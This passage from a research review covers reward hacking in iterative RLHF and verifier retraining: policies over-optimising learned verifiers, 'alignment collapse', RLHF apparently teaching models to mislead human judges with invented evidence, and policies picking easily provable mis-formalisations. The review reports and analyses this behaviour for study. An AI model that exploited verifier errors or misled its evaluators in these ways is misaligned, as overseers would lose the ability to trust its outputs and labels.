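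Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the proxy had been retrained on new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the responses, which leaves the policy with few alternatives to learn from. Starting each round from a mixture of the old and new policies' weights gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most still didn't recover.

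### Frozen and refitted verifiers

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compares frozen and refitted verifiers in an experiment small enough to run on a laptop. A program is a short sequence of operations such as "add 1" and "square", and its gold reward is the fraction of eight test cases it passes. The learned verifier is a linear model that predicts this reward without running the program, using the program's length, the operations it contains and the pairs of adjacent operations. The researchers fitted the verifier to 1,000 random programs for each of 60 tasks.

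Choosing the best of n programs by running them raised gold reward from 0.079 with one sample to 0.831 with 2,048. Choosing by the learned verifier's score instead raised gold reward only until about n = 512. By n = 2,048, gold reward had fallen to 0.104, although the verifier's score kept rising.

They then refitted the verifier over ten rounds. In each round they sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 that the verifier ranked highest, and added the results to its training data. The gold reward of its top choice rose from 0.154 to 0.306, using 320 labels per task. With a frozen verifier, gold reward fell from 0.154 to 0.125. This drop is probably due to chance, because neither the verifier nor the source of the programs changed between rounds.

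Refitting still helped in a larger version with about 10 billion possible programs, but gold reward no longer declined without it. It levelled off at about 0.19 under the weak frozen verifier and was still rising at n = 4,096 with a stronger one. Refitting raised the final gold reward from 0.180 to 0.312 for the weak verifier and from 0.272 to 0.358 for the strong one.

In both versions, labelling the programs the verifier ranked highest helped about as much as labelling ten times as many random programs. In the larger one, 300 labels on top-ranked programs improved the verifier's choices more than 3,000 labels on random programs did. Labelling the programs the verifier was least certain about was hardly better than labelling at random.

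This advantage disappeared on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, where one verifier had to score programs for many different problems. With 720 labels, choosing programs to label at random did slightly better than choosing the top-ranked ones. Reddy M and Karmakar tested and ruled out two explanations. They suspect that labelling top-ranked programs corrects the scores of programs like these but makes the ranking worse elsewhere.

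In their most realistic experiment, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP with GRPO for 400 steps. The verifier was again a simple linear model, fitted at first to 1,600 programs that they had executed. In two runs, they refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the policy's recent programs. They labelled these programs by executing them in one run and by using a language-model judge in the other.

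| Reward during training | Final proxy reward | Final gold reward | Highest gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen verifier | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Verifier refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Verifier refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results for every program | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

Refitting the verifier on test results achieved 86% of the final gold reward that full testing did, with about a tenth as many tests after the initial fit. Refitting on the judge's labels also helped, but much less. Those labels differed from the test results by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each refit trained the verifier on some of the judge's mistakes.

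Each row of the table is a single run. In the last row, the run with full testing, gold reward also fell, from 0.687 to 0.460, although that run had no proxy to exploit. Some of the decline in the other runs therefore probably comes from the training set-up, or from which problems came up in the final steps.

Reddy M and Karmakar found that the labels repaired the verifier but didn't show when it most needed repair. At each refit, they measured how far the verifier's scores were from the test results. They had expected larger errors when the policy was exploiting the verifier more, and hoped to use them as a warning, but the correlation over 15 refits was only 0.06.

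How a verifier learns from labels also matters. In a separate experiment with a language model as judge, showing the judge a list of its past errors raised its average error from 0.352 to 0.397. Fitting a small model to the judge's scores and features of the code cut the error to 0.146. A simpler correction that only rescales the scores can't change which response ranks highest, so it can't improve selection.

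### When the policy shapes its next verifier

In the loop, the policy writes the data that its next verifier learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse what ordinary training ignores about this. Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the verifier's, and let φ*(θ) be the verifier that results from retraining on that policy's responses. If J is the average proxy reward (minus any KL penalty), its full rate of change is:

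$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{ordinary training}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering}}$$

Ordinary training follows only the first term, as if the verifier would never change. The policy moves towards responses that the current verifier overrates, and these then dominate the next round of training data. Retraining therefore reinforces the errors instead of removing them, which Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse.

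Retraining a verifier on true labels for responses it overrated can make it worse. In small simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that collapse was especially likely when the verifier was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a verifier can probably correct its scores in one region only by getting another region wrong, and the policy then moves to the region with the new errors. A larger verifier often made ordinary retraining work much better.

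Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the steering term to the reward. For a verifier trained to minimise squared error, the simplified version is:

$$\text{correction} = -(r - U)\,\|\nabla_\varphi r\|^2$$

Here r is the verifier's score, U is the true reward, and the last factor measures how much retraining on the response would change its score. If the verifier gives a response 5 when its true reward is 2, and the last factor is 0.5, the correction is −1.5. Swapping the score and the true reward makes the correction +1.5. An overrated response loses reward now because retraining would lower its score later.

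The formula needs the true reward of each response. Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that uses the difference between the verifier's current score and its score before the last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, this version lowers its reward further.

They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight candidates and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another 1-billion-parameter model supplied the "true" preferences, and a larger Qwen model compared the final policies on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the version with true preferences beat ordinary retraining 63.2% of the time. The version without true preferences won 54.6%, but almost half of its comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers that figure to 52.5%.

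The first result isn't a fair comparison because the correction used true preferences to assess the candidates, while ordinary retraining used them only to train the verifier. The second result is fairer but weak, since a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06.

The remedy also assumes that the labels are right. If U is the judgement of a person whom the policy can mislead, the correction favours responses that the person will overrate. The full steering term also risks rewarding a response for making the next verifier give higher scores in general, because it covers the effect of retraining on all scores.

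### Verifiers trained alongside the policy

DeepSeek used the loop to train a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program can reliably check (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Mathematicians scored a set of proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to predict the scores. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that wasn't there, so the mathematicians also graded its written analyses. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades.

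Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, without making the verifier's scores less accurate. The verifier was trained to raise that grade, so the increase may overstate the real improvement.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and labelling by hand took longer. DeepSeek moved to an automatic procedure in which the verifier analyses each new proof many times and repeated meta-verification tests whether the flaws it reports are real. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets full marks. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that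 these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If each attempt has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent attempts will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of flaw, more attempts won't help. The flawed proof gets full marks, and the next verifier is trained on that label.

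Experts graded the finished model's best competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results are good evidence that the loop hadn't collapsed, but weaker evidence of how often the verifier passes a wrong proof during training, because the experts saw only the highest-scoring proofs from a long search.

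*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses the critic from proximal policy optimisation as a verifier. The algorithm already trains this extra network to predict rewards, so developers can get it with almost no extra work. If the reward comes from an exact checker, the critic learns to predict correctness. The researchers froze a critic after 800 steps and used it as the reward for a new run without the checker. Given a correct and a wrong response from late in the original run, it scored the correct one higher 96% of the time. But those responses came from a policy trained on true outcomes, and the critic could be much less accurate on responses from a policy trained against it.

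### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that uses a set of rubrics to compare pairs of responses to open-ended requests, such as creative writing. During training, the developers kept updating the critic on the policy's responses to tasks with exact checks. According to the report, this "grounds its more subjective judgments in verifiable data", but its account of the method includes no test of that claim.

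Some skills could carry over, so a critic that learns to spot contradictions in mathematics may also spot them in an essay. But an exact check on a sum doesn't show whether a story is moving or advice is tactful, and a policy can exploit the critic's errors in judging those qualities while the critic remains accurate on mathematics.

The closest evidence on whether verifiers transfer to new problems is discouraging. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws, so even within mathematics, skill at finding answers didn't carry over well to checking proofs. Reddy M and Karmakar fitted verifiers to 486 Python problems and tested them on 487 others. When the simpler verifier chose among four programs, it achieved 33% of the gold reward that perfect selection would have. With 256 programs, it achieved only 1.6%, and a stronger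 verifier achieved 5.2%. Both verifiers used only features of the code's text and structure, so a language model should transfer better.

A more direct test would be to train the critic on mathematics and code, then use it as the reward in a third subject where exact answers exist but only the researchers see them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stops improving.

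### When people approve wrong answers

On uncheckable tasks, the new labels usually come from people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a policy with RLHF makes people worse at judging its answers. They used questions about long stories and programming problems with known answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. For the stories, the researchers used one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences.

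| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before training, % | After training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. After training, wrong answers about the stories used more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

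The story results now look unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found serious errors. The reward model received the question and the argument but not the story, so it could reward correctness only by guessing. They also report that in about 86–88% of examples, the story given to the policy was cut too short to contain the answer. Under these conditions, a policy can earn more reward only by sounding plausible. When they fixed these problems for the general reward model, they found no evidence that training made the policy more misleading.

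Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming experiment, which has a different limitation: its reward was an incomplete test suite, a kind of verifier already known to pass wrong programs. Wen and colleagues chose the two simplest tests because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The result shows that people can also miss errors that such tests miss, but not that learning from human preferences produces those errors. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but how strongly ordinary training produces this effect remains uncertain.

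Even a modest effect would matter for retraining, because it would make the labels less accurate as the policy changes. Suppose people approve 90% of correct programs and 60% of all the programs they see. If they approve 30% of wrong programs, as they did before training, half the programs are correct. If they approve 48% of wrong programs, as they did afterwards, only 29% are correct. A developer who measured the human error rate only before training would therefore believe that the policy was right half the time. Refitting on these labels would also teach the verifier to accept the errors that had fooled people. Giving the evaluators more time or better tools might help, but the developer can find out only by comparing some of their labels with a more careful check.

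### When the formal statement is wrong

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, however convincing the text around it sounds. But it checks the statement it receives, which may differ from the one the user meant.

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list, along with a proof that it works. Someone writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order" and forgets to add that it must contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof that it does is valid. Translating a requirement into a formal language can also change its meaning in subtler ways. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and some statements that look false are provable.

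The same limit applies outside mathematics. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 verifiers for robots and concludes that formal rules can give strong guarantees, but only when the rules, the measurements and the assumptions about physics represent the task accurately. One of its examples is a rule that a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table, which a robot could satisfy without picking anything up.

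The risk is greater if the policy writes the formal statement as well as the proof. When people write the statements, their mistakes probably vary, so a method that exploits one may not work on the next. A policy that translates requests itself can earn reward by choosing whichever interpretation is easiest to prove, and training would reinforce this on every request. Refitting the verifier on more checked proofs wouldn't correct the problem, because the labels only record whether each proof establishes its formal statement, so someone has to compare that statement with the original request.
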